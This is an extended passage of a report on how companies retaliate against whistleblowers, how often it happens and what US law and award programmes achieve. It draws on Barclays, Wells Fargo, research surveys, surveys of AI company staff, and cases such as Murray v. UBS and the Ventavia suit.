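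The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority fined Barclays' CEO a combined £642,430 in May 2018, according to the FCA. That was about 14% of the £4.6 million in pay and share awards that the PRA attributed to him for the preceding year. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but he kept his job. The bank cut his bonus by £500,000 (XpertHR's *Barclays CEO fined £642k over whistleblower probe*). New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million that December (Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018)). Until the end of 2020, British regulators also required the bank to report any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, the first such requirement for any firm, according to the Bank of England.

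### Wells Fargo: dismissals and termination notices

Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened as many as two million accounts that customers had not asked for. Regulators imposed penalties of $185 million in 2016. Former employees then said the bank had punished them for objecting. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, had called the ethics line and emailed human resources in September 2013 about instructions to open phoney accounts. Eight days after the email, the bank dismissed him for lateness, according to CNNMoney's *Wells Fargo Admits to Signs of Worker Retaliation*.

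Birinder Kaur Shankar, a sales representative in Colorado, alleged that the bank's ethics line passed her complaints to the managers concerned, who "would then start collecting write-up data on me" (Fortune, 2016). She settled with the bank in 2015.

Bankers dismissed by Wells Fargo often could not escape the bank by changing employers. When certain bankers and brokers leave a firm, it must state the reason on a Form U5. The form goes into a database that other firms check before hiring, run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's self-regulatory body. Lawyers and regulators told NPR (2016) that the database serves a good purpose, stopping dishonest brokers from moving to a new firm and cheating more customers. But it also lets a former employer damage someone's job prospects by writing one sentence on the form.

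A Los Angeles banker called Jeremy, who withheld his surname, complained to his managers about fake sales. He told NPR that in late 2008 Wells Fargo gave him a choice between resigning and facing an investigation into whether he had opened accounts without permission. He resigned. Other banks seemed keen to hire him and then went silent after a background check, until one manager told him that his U5 termination notice recorded him as having admitted opening unauthorised accounts, which he denies. A banker who wants to correct such an entry may have to sue, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. Another former employee, Ashley, was earning $12 an hour five years after Wells Fargo had recorded her "failure to perform job duties", according to WVTF (2016). Three senators suggested that the bank might have filed inaccurate notices to retaliate, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016).

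Wells Fargo called the claims disturbing and hired an outside party to review the cases of employees who had lost their jobs within 12 months of calling the ethics line. In January 2017 its chief executive, Tim Sloan, said that "a few cases out of the hundreds reviewed raised questions". The review covered only callers who had given their names, about 40% of the total. Managers might have recognised some of the anonymous callers from the details they reported.

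The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and has ruled against Wells Fargo several times. In April 2017 it ordered the bank to reinstate a Los Angeles manager and pay him about $5.4 million. He had not found work in banking since losing his job in 2010 (OSHA (2017)). In July 2017 it ordered the bank to reinstate a manager from Pomona, California, dismissed in 2011, and pay her $577,500, according to OSHA. A third order required the bank to pay more than $22 million over its 2019 dismissal of a senior manager in Chicago (OSHA's *US Department of Labor orders Wells Fargo to pay more than $22M* (2022)). Either side can contest these preliminary orders before a judge. Wells Fargo objected that OSHA had held no hearing on the merits in the $5.4 million case (Reuters' *Wells Fargo Has to Pay a WhistleBlower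 $5.4 Million* (2017)), and it made a similar objection to the Chicago order.

AI researchers have no equivalent of the U5. Word of mouth is easier to escape than a database entry, but also harder to challenge.

### The usual sequence

Corporate retaliation tends to follow a sequence. An employee reports a problem and, if the report is anonymous, someone looks for its author. Managers then accuse the employee of misconduct or a breach of confidence, and the employee leaves. The former employee may then face lawyers, investigators or bad references.

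| Step | Enron | Theranos | Wirecard | Barclays | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Internal | Internal, then regulators and press | Internal, then press | Anonymous letters | Internal |
| Search for the author | None; she came forward | Yes | Alleged | Yes, but it failed | Little need; many gave their names |
| Reporter treated as the problem | By Fastow, second-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alleged |
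| Charge of misconduct or breach | None | Yes, after exit | None known | None | Yes |
| Exit | None; transfer at her request | Resignation | Resignation under pressure | None known | Dismissal or resignation |
| Pursuit afterwards | None | Lawyers and investigators | Alleged | None | Termination notices |

Only the Theranos case clearly has all six steps, and the whistleblowers there left before the company searched for the newspaper's sources. It is unclear whether Wirecard made such a search, because Gill had worked on the inquiry openly, but he alleges that the board set up an anonymous reporting programme to weed out "troublemakers", according to *The Power of the Small* in Fraud Conference News.

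Treating the whistleblower as the problem draws attention away from the allegations. Balwani's reply to Holmes made the issue whether Shultz understood statistics, and Braun's remark to investors made it the leaker's motives. Neither man had to show that the allegations were false. A charge of misconduct then gives the company a reason to punish the employee that a court might accept. Resignation suits the company even better, because it can later say that the employee chose to leave. Resignation also cuts off the employee's access to evidence, which helps explain why Gill copied data before he left.

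The sequence can also stop early. At Enron, human resources and the lawyers protected Watkins from Fastow. At Barclays, the advice to stop was followed for less than two weeks, and the author stayed anonymous because the security team could not get the video footage. Such luck may be rarer at a technology company, which can often check who opened or copied a document.

### Telling pretext from a real breach

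An employer can usually point to some rule that the whistleblower broke, and sometimes the breach is real. Gill took company data. Surekha Gangakhedkar, a Theranos manager, took documents with her when she resigned, despite her non-disclosure agreement, because she feared the company would blame her for its failures. David, a former Wells Fargo banker in Florida, accepted a credit card application that a customer's relative had signed. He says his manager had approved it and the bank really dismissed him for reporting colleagues. To tell whether a stated reason is a pretext, an investigator has to ask how the employer would have treated someone who committed the same breach but had reported nothing.

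Timing is the easiest evidence to find. The eight days between Bado's email and his dismissal look suspicious, but Wells Fargo had more than 260,000 employees, and some would have lost their jobs soon after complaining by coincidence. Employees who expect to lose their jobs may also complain to gain protection. A long gap doesn't clear the employer either, because a manager can wait for the employee to make a mistake. A better test is to compare the dismissal rate of people who complained with that of similar people who did not. Sloan described a review of individual cases, which could easily miss retaliation backed by plausible paperwork.

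The treatment of comparable staff is stronger evidence. In the Chicago case, Wells Fargo said it had removed the manager in a restructuring, but OSHA found that it had treated other managers removed in the restructuring differently. In David's case, an investigator would look for bankers who had accepted similar applications without reporting anyone. If they had kept their jobs, his explanation would become much more likely.

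Employers sometimes change their explanation for a dismissal. Wells Fargo at first gave no reason for dismissing the Chicago manager and later cited the restructuring. A company may stay silent on its lawyers' advice, so a late explanation is weaker evidence of retaliation than two explanations that contradict each other.

Records made before the report are valuable because nobody could have written them in response to it. The Los Angeles manager in the $5.4 million case had received positive appraisals until he reported two of his bankers, which made his sudden dismissal hard to explain. Shankar alleged that her managers began collecting write-ups only after she complained. Earlier records can also help an employer. Written warnings about Bado's lateness from before his first complaint would make the bank's explanation far more credible.

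Often the report and the breach both contribute to the decision. In the Los Angeles manager's case, OSHA applied a contributing-factor standard, under which the employee need only show that the report played some part in the dismissal, not that it was the only reason.

At AI companies, comparing an employee's treatment with that of other staff may matter most and be hardest to do. If a confidentiality rule is so broad that many employees break it, managers can enforce it against only the employee who complained and truthfully say that he or she broke it. An investigator looking into OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 would want to know what happened to colleagues who shared similar material with outsiders. But a small research team may have no such colleagues, and the company holds the records that would show whether there were any.

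## How often whistleblowers are punished: counts and surveys

Case histories show how employers retaliate but not how often. Researchers have tried to measure the rate by counting well-known cases, interviewing whistleblowers and surveying ordinary employees, and their results range from about 8% to 84%. Most of that spread seems to come from whom the researchers studied and what they counted as retaliation.

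### Known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, preferring interviews with the whistleblower and reports from established news outlets. Between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation (57–67%). Because the sample is small, sampling error adds roughly 17 percentage points either way.

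The sample is also an odd mixture. Intelligence was the most common industry, and three cases came from the US National Security Agency. Two of the 30 people were outsiders, including Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Of the four who received death threats, one had reported on an aircraft engine maker, one on a nuclear services company, one on a Swiss bank, and one, a United Nations official, on the Sudanese government. Death threats are weaker evidence about the employer than dismissals, because a colleague or a stranger can send them.

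Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low because stress clouds people's judgement and because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. A collection of AI and technology cases by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, suggests that the second reason matters a lot. It contains six people who gave their names, over most of a decade, and 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists from a single year.

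For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for small sums, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had first exposed it. In 27 cases it was an employee.

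Ten of those employees concealed their identities, and the names of the other 17 became known. The researchers found that 82% of the named employees, or about 14 people, had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly, though the paper's introduction presents this as what the employees alleged. Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town, to escape harassment.

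Dyck and colleagues note that these employees chose to come forward, presumably because they expected to gain more than they would lose, so those who stayed silent might have fared worse. But the sample also leaves out frauds that companies stopped before the public heard of them. In those cases an internal report worked, and the reporter may have had a much easier time. In 29% of the cases with a named employee, there was a suit for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had dismissed the person for reporting internally or the person had gone public in revenge for a dismissal.

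The study's evidence on journalists is better because it compared 17 who had exposed frauds with 154 colleagues in similar jobs. The 17 had done better in their later careers. The study made no such comparison for employees, so nobody knows how many of the 14 would have lost their jobs anyway when the fraud came out, since some of the companies went bankrupt.

*Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) is a study of whistleblowers who had brought qui tam suits, which private individuals bring on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. With help from the Justice Department, the researchers identified 17 cases that drug makers had settled between 2001 and 2009. They traced 42 whistleblowers and interviewed 26, of whom 22 had worked for the company they reported.

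Eighteen of the 22 insiders (82%) said the company had pressured them. This matches the figure for large corporate frauds only by coincidence, because the two studies counted different things. Seven of the insiders described slights such as silence from colleagues or a worse sales territory. Five described threats, five lost their jobs, and five said someone had blocked them from getting another job. Four reported offers of promotion or money to keep quiet, which most people would call bribery rather than retaliation. If only job losses count, the rate is 23%.

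The Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) dismissed the study as "really a summary of conversations with 26 people". That describes the method fairly, and Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that memories may be faulty and that they relied on what people were willing to tell them. They also studied only successful suits. Whistleblowers who lost may well have suffered more, since they received no money.

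The largest of these studies, published by the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe in 1999, covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept silent. Employers had dismissed or forced out 69% of those who reported internally and about 84% of those who reported externally, according to *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, India Environment Portal's interview with one of the researchers. The sample grew out of a list of nearly 1,000 people who had telephoned one man, apparently about their own cases. It probably underrepresents employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, because they would have had little reason to call.

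The gap between 69% and 84% may reflect punishment for reporting outside the organization, but it may also arise because employees who have just lost their jobs are more likely to call a regulator. A survey by the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for stronger legal protection, has a similar problem, because people who contact such a group or answer its questions often have a grievance. As many as half of the whistleblowers who responded said they had lost their jobs, according to EHS Today's *Whistle-Blowers Face Retaliation*.

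### Ordinary employees

Some scholars have long suspected that such samples exaggerate retaliation. Near and Miceli's (1996) research review, *Whistle-Blowing*, asked whether most whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and argued that scattered work in separate fields had helped perpetuate myths. A safer method is to survey a broad group of employees and ask those who have reported wrongdoing what happened next.

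The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, has surveyed employees since 1994. Its *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 26 kinds of misconduct and used an online panel of 75,495 employees in 42 countries, surveyed between August 2022 and January 2023. As global medians, 65% of employees had seen misconduct in the past year, 72% of those had reported it, and 46% of those who reported said they had experienced retaliation after some or all of their reports. Earlier surveys in the series found that retaliation tends to begin within three weeks of a report and can continue for a year or more.

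The newest American figures are in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025), which the accounting firm Deloitte sponsored. More than 2,800 employees took part. In 2023, 46% had observed misconduct, 64% of those had reported it, and 49% of those who reported it perceived retaliation. Multiplying these rates shows that about 14% of all employees reported misconduct and perceived retaliation. If half of them had lost their jobs, 7% of the workforce would have been dismissed for reporting misconduct. That is hard to believe, so most of the retaliation they described must have been milder than dismissal.

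The American rate has also risen surprisingly fast. It was 15% in 2009 and 22% in 2011, according to IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012), and it was still 22% in 2013. By the next survey it had reached 44%, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). Retaliation itself probably did not triple between 2009 and 2023. Employees may have become more willing to call a snub retaliation, and the Initiative has changed both its questions and the companies that collect its data. It warns against comparing its recent global figures with those from before 2020.

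Other surveys give lower numbers. The accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 people at large organisations in 53 countries for its Global Integrity Report 2024. Among employees, 17% said they had suffered or witnessed retaliation, compared with four in ten board members. Both groups include people who had never reported anything, so the rate among those who had could be much higher.

The lowest figure comes from a study by Marcia Miceli of Ohio State University, in which about 8% of respondents said they had experienced retaliation, according to vLex's *Whistle-Blowers Face Retaliation*. The study found that retaliation was more likely if stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance, if the wrongdoing harmed the public, or if the complaint remained unresolved. A warning that could delay the launch of an AI model would meet the first condition, and it might meet the third if the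 company launched anyway.

Anonymous whistleblowers also seemed more likely to suffer retaliation. Miceli suggested that managers who identify them may regard them as disloyal or cowardly. An American ethics survey described by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2013) found a similar pattern. Retaliation followed 17% of first reports to a supervisor, 27% of reports to upper management and 40% of reports to a company hotline.

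Hotline users fared worst, perhaps because their reports would have been riskier through any channel. Employees take small problems to a supervisor they trust, and use a hotline when the matter is serious or the supervisor is involved. The finding still matters for an employee who chooses the hotline because it seems safe.

### Health and income afterwards

The drug-fraud study gives the most detail on what later happened to whistleblowers. Thirteen of the 26 reported health problems that they linked to stress, including panic attacks, insomnia, migraines and shingles. Six reported a divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. At least eight insiders described their financial losses as devastating, and one sold two houses, lost cars to repossession and used up a retirement fund. The four outsiders reported no comparable problems, which suggests that the damage came more from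 losing a career than from the lawsuit.

The lawsuits made things worse by lasting 4.9 years on average, and during that time many whistleblowers secretly recorded colleagues for investigators. Every whistleblower eventually received a share of the money, with a median of $3 million after lawyers' fees and taxes. Most thought this was small for what they had been through, although 22 of the 26 still felt they had done something important.

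Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry after the settlement. Blacklisting explains some of that, but a person with $3 million may also prefer to retire or change careers. Stress-related illness is common among people who have never reported anyone, and Kesselheim and colleagues had no comparison group to show how much of it the reporting caused.

Career outcomes are more mixed among famous whistleblowers. Beri and Baker found that reporting harmed the career prospects of 43–57% of them, made little or no difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%. Their example of someone it helped is Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million and became a well-known campaigner, but her case is unusual because few people who report a problem at work become the subject of a film. In AIWI's six named cases, three people founded organisations and one stayed at the company. Another, Lukasz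 Krupski, won two legal cases after reporting safety concerns at Tesla, received about £10,000 and remained unemployed.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Who was counted | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLex, on Miceli's study | Survey respondents | Retaliation they reported | About 8% |
| IR Impact, on the 2011 US survey | Employees who had reported misconduct | Anything from snubs to pay cuts | 22% |
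| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, global | Employees who had reported misconduct | Any perceived retaliation | 46% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US | Employees who had reported misconduct | Any perceived retaliation | 49% |
| Beri and Baker | 30 notable whistleblowers | Anything from harassment to death threats | 57–67% |
| India Environment Portal, on Rothschild and Miethe | 394 whistleblowers | Dismissal or forced departure | 69% internal, 84% external |
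| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees in large frauds | Dismissal, forced resignation or changed duties | 82% |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 22 insiders in successful suits | Any pressure, including bribes | 82% |

Differences in how studies define retaliation explain part of the spread in rates, but the kind of person sampled must matter more. Rothschild and Miethe found rates of 69% and above with a narrow definition, while the surveys of ordinary employees found rates below 50% with a broader definition that included snubs, which should have raised their rates.

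Nearly all the figures also depend on whistleblowers' own accounts. Someone who has just reported a manager may mistake an already planned reorganisation for retaliation. Others never learn that they missed a promotion because of their report. Surveys of people in work also leave out whistleblowers who were dismissed and have not found another job. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, for example, surveys only people employed for at least 20 hours a week.

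Counting only well-known cases probably distorts the measured retaliation rate the most. Suppose that 1,000 employees report a problem and their employers punish 200 of them, a true rate of 20%. Punished employees often sue, talk to journalists or have nothing left to lose by going public, so suppose that 30% of their cases become known. The other 800 mostly go back to work, so suppose that only 2% of their cases become known. The public record then holds 60 cases with retaliation and 16 without. Anyone who studies those 76 cases will find retaliation in 79% of them, almost four times the true rate, even if they code every case correctly.

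The percentages are invented, but the calculation works for any others. The result depends on how much more likely punished cases are to become public than unpunished ones, which here is 15 times as likely (30% divided by 2%). The true odds of punishment are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 15 gives odds of 15 to 4 in the public record, so 79% of public cases involve punishment.

Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of famous cases. To estimate the rate among all whistleblowers, we can assume how many times more likely a case is to become famous if there was retaliation, convert the percentages to odds, divide them by that ratio, and convert the results back to percentages.

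| How much likelier a punished case is to become public | True rate implied by 57–67% in famous cases |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 57–67% |
| 2 times | 40–50% |
| 5 times | 21–29% |
| 15 times | 8–12% |

Nobody has measured the ratio. Companies often settle with people they have dismissed and require them to keep quiet. In industries where such agreements are common, the public record could understate retaliation, and the ratio could even be below one.

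Fear also distorts the measured rate of retaliation. Employees who expect harsh treatment often say nothing, so reports come disproportionately from workplaces where reporting is fairly safe. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation had been a deterrent in at least 43% of cases, even among people who did report. An employee who has stayed silent may therefore underestimate their own risk by looking at the average rate.

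### A base rate for an internal report

Surveys of ordinary employees are the best guide to the risk of making an ordinary report to a manager or compliance office. A fair estimate is that about one in four employees who make such a report will experience something they regard as retaliation. This estimate lies between the older American results of 15–22% and the recent ones of 44–49%. It is closer to the older results because the recent ones imply so much retaliation across the workforce. The true figure could easily be one in ten or one in two.

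The chance of losing the job is lower, and it is even less certain because the headline figures do not separate dismissals from snubs. If 10% of those who experience retaliation are dismissed, the risk is 2–3% per report, and if 30% are, the risk is 7–8%. The risk is probably below 10%, but these shares are guesses. The famous cases are a better guide than these figures for someone whose internal report has failed and who is about to go to the press under their own name.

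A report of a serious safety failure at an AI company probably carries a higher risk of retaliation than the average workplace report, because most reports concern smaller matters and few threaten a product the company depends on for revenue. None of these studies sampled AI companies separately, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Surveys of AI company staff

An October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency asked AI workers whether they had ever kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. 82% said yes, and 54% said it had happened more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting.

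The headline overstates what the survey found about safety. The 82% would include an engineer who let an inflated accuracy figure pass, or someone who kept quiet once in a ten-year career. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause in AI capability, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, though worry may also be common in the industry.

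The reasons people gave are more informative. Companies have used equity as leverage over employees, as Kokotajlo's case shows, but there is little evidence of blacklisting in AI. Fear of being blacklisted can keep employees silent even if no blacklist exists, and those who stay silent never find out whether the fear was justified.

*Call on AI Companies*, a statement from an AIWI-led campaign, draws on interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which fits the surveys of ordinary employees better than the famous cases. The campaign wants companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so it had a reason to choose striking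 quotations. The interviews show what some insiders fear, but not how common those fears are.

Other employees have spoken privately to outside researchers. For a report that TIME described in 2024, the company Gladstone AI collected concerns from staff at several labs and withheld the names of the people and their employers. One person thought their lab had a lax approach to safety. The secrecy suggests caution, but people may ask for anonymity because they are breaking a confidentiality agreement, not only because they fear punishment for the warning itself.

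A survey limited to employees of frontier AI developers could give better numbers. AIWI developed one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the university's ethics board approved it. The survey covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes questions about details only insiders would know.

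Employees still decide whether to take part. Those with a grievance have more reason to respond, while the most frightened may not trust any promise of anonymity, and these two biases may not cancel out. Sampling randomly from staff lists would avoid part of the problem, but only the companies have the lists. The U.S. government has surveyed its own employees this way. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compared federal employees' answers about wrongdoing and retaliation in 2010 with answers from a similar 1992 survey.

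## What law and money achieved for fraud whistleblowers

American law often lets people sue an employer that punishes them for reporting fraud, and the government sometimes pays them for the information. The money usually arrives years after the harm, so much of its value depends on whether the prospect of a lawsuit or an award deters managers from retaliating and encourages more employees to report fraud.

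### A retaliation claim from complaint to remedy

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies and their contractors. It covers reports of securities fraud, a few other kinds of fraud, and violations of rules set by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Employees who are mistaken are still protected if their belief was reasonable. They can report internally to a supervisor, or externally to a federal agency or Congress.

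An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to OSHA, the Labor Department agency that ruled against Wells Fargo. OSHA investigates and can order the employer to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can move the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

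Trevor Murray took that route. He wrote reports on bonds backed by commercial property loans for clients of the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to write them independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to publish reports that suited their business strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint. The bank has said the dismissal was part of a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs, while Murray points to his excellent performance reviews, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025).

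Under the contributing-factor standard, Murray had to prove that his complaints played some part in his dismissal. If he did, UBS could still win, but only by showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed him anyway. That is a heavier burden than the usual one of showing that something is more likely than not. Placing this burden on the employer helps employees because the employer holds most of the records and knows how it chose whom to dismiss.

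The jury sided with Murray. He was due $653,300 in lost pay, $250,000 for other harm and about $1.77 million for legal fees and costs, according to the law firm Miller Nash. The fees and costs were almost twice the damages, so few employees could afford such a case if the law did not make a losing employer pay the employee's legal bills.

UBS appealed, and in 2022 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). An employee has to prove that the report contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer acted out of hostility. The justices said, for example, that a manager who removes a whistleblower can be liable even if the manager sincerely believes the person would be happier in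 a job without SEC duties. Hostility is hard to prove when an employer leaves no written sign of it, so the ruling removed a serious obstacle for whistleblowers.

Murray then lost the verdict a second time. The trial judge had told jurors they could count his complaints as a contributing factor if the complaints "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit held that this was too loose, because a report must help cause the dismissal. For example, if a company has already decided to dismiss someone for other reasons, that person's complaint might lead it to consult lawyers first, which affects how the dismissal happens but doesn't help cause it. One of the three judges dissented. The majority found only that the jury might have misunderstood the instruction.

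Murray asked the Supreme Court to restore the looser wording, but in November 2025 it declined to hear the case. More than 13 years after losing his job, he had persuaded a jury and won unanimously in the Supreme Court but still had no enforceable award. Other appeals courts have used the looser wording, though mostly in cases about different statutes, so an employee's chances may depend partly on where the employer can be sued. The standard itself also applies well beyond finance. About a dozen other federal laws and California's general whistleblower statute use it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024).

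### Who must receive the report

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a second retaliation claim with better terms. Employees can go straight to federal court, have at least three years to do so and can recover double their lost pay. But the Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that only people who have reported to the SEC can bring this claim.

Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company that owns data centres, said the company had fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The US Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

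Many companies want employees to raise problems internally first, but the ruling gives a well-advised employee a reason to contact the SEC before telling a manager. Many whistleblowers report internally first, and those dismissed before contacting the SEC have only the Sarbanes-Oxley claim, with its short deadline.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC | Nobody in particular, but the employee must be trying to stop fraud on the government |
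| Where the claim starts | Labor Department | Federal court | Federal court |
| Deadline | 180 days | Six years, or three from discovering the facts, up to ten | Three years |
| Lost pay | Once, with interest | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |

### How many retaliation claims succeed

Very few whistleblowers won retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley at first. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 13 of the 361 cases that OSHA decided (3.6%) and 6 of the 93 that administrative judges decided (6.5%).

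Many whistleblowers lost their cases before anyone considered why they had been fired. Some had missed the 90-day filing deadline. Others worked for an unlisted subsidiary, or had reported something the department did not consider fraud against shareholders. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law too narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Congress later doubled the deadline to 180 days and extended the law to cover most subsidiaries.

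The low rates may also reflect weak complaints, since filing with OSHA is free and someone fired for poor work may sincerely believe it was for reporting fraud. Employers also often settle strong claims before a decision. In the Labor Department's later tallies, rulings for employees remain a small fraction of closed Sarbanes-Oxley cases, and settlements are far more common. An employee's chance of getting some money is therefore much higher than 3.6%, but a settlement seldom restores the job, and its terms are usually secret.

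Sarbanes-Oxley also makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to deliberately retaliate against a person for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal crime. Prosecutors have hardly ever used this provision, so the worst outcome a manager who orders a dismissal can realistically expect is that the company pays.

### Awards from the SEC

Dodd-Frank also requires the SEC to pay for useful information. If a tip leads to a case with penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A whistleblower can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it pays. A whistleblower can therefore collect an award without the employer learning who they are, which is not possible when bringing a retaliation claim.

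The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the tips. Excluding those, there was roughly one award for every 300 tips, although the awards were mostly for tips from earlier years. The SEC refused awards to 275 people. One whistleblower who qualified received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money from the wrongdoer.

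The previous year's total was more than four times as large, at over $255 million for 47 people (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). Totals swing widely because a few large cases dominate them. A single award in 2023 was $279 million. Still, the fall has lasted more than a year. The SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, published by Whistleblower Network News, an outlet that takes the whistleblowers' side. By August 2026, payments for the year were slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was the smallest in the programme's history, according to Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026), from the same outlet.

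An employee deciding whether to risk a career cannot count on such an award, because it depends on the SEC bringing a case, winning it and collecting the fine, none of which the employee controls.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government. The whistleblower files the suit in secret and gives the government the evidence. The Justice Department then has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, and it often takes years. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and the whistleblower usually receives 15–30% of what the government recovers.

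Qui tam suits bring in far more money than the SEC's programme. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of them in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Such suits produced more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

The government may never collect much of that money. The total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. The judgment was on appeal when The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* reported that the government had not yet recovered any of it. Without that judgment, the year's total would be below the previous record of $6.1 billion, set in 2014. Whistleblowers received only $330 million, about 6% of the qui tam total, according to National Law Review's *Government False Claims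 Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026). Leaving out the Janssen judgment raises their share to about 9%, still well below the legal minimum for most cases. Some shares were probably still being negotiated at the end of the year.

The government can also end a suit that it has declined to join. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in September 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three of the sites where Pfizer tested its Covid-19 vaccine. She repeatedly told her supervisors that staff were departing from the trial's protocol and breaking regulations, and she recommended pausing enrolment. Ventavia fired her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines regulator, saying she was not a "good fit". Judge Willett (2026) set out this history in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, a ruling of 13 November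 2026 that went against her on every point.

Jackson had sued Pfizer, Ventavia and another contractor for defrauding the government, which bought the vaccine. The government at first left her to pursue the suit alone, but later stepped in and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, rested on "misinformation" and conflicted with public-health policy. The appeals court held that the government was entitled to do this.

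Her retaliation claim failed separately. The trial court held that she had not adequately alleged that she did anything the False Claims Act protects, or that Ventavia knew she had. The act protects efforts to stop fraud on the government, and an employee who warns that a clinical trial is badly run may not be alleging fraud. Neither court decided why Ventavia dismissed her. Her case is the closest in this section to that of an AI researcher who reports unsafe testing, because she complained mainly about how Ventavia ran the trial, not about false billing.

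### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

Several defendants argue that qui tam suits are unconstitutional because they give private citizens a power that belongs to the president. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who accused her employer and related companies of sending false diagnosis codes to Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans. The judge reasoned that a person who sues on behalf of the United States is a government officer, and that the president must appoint such officers.

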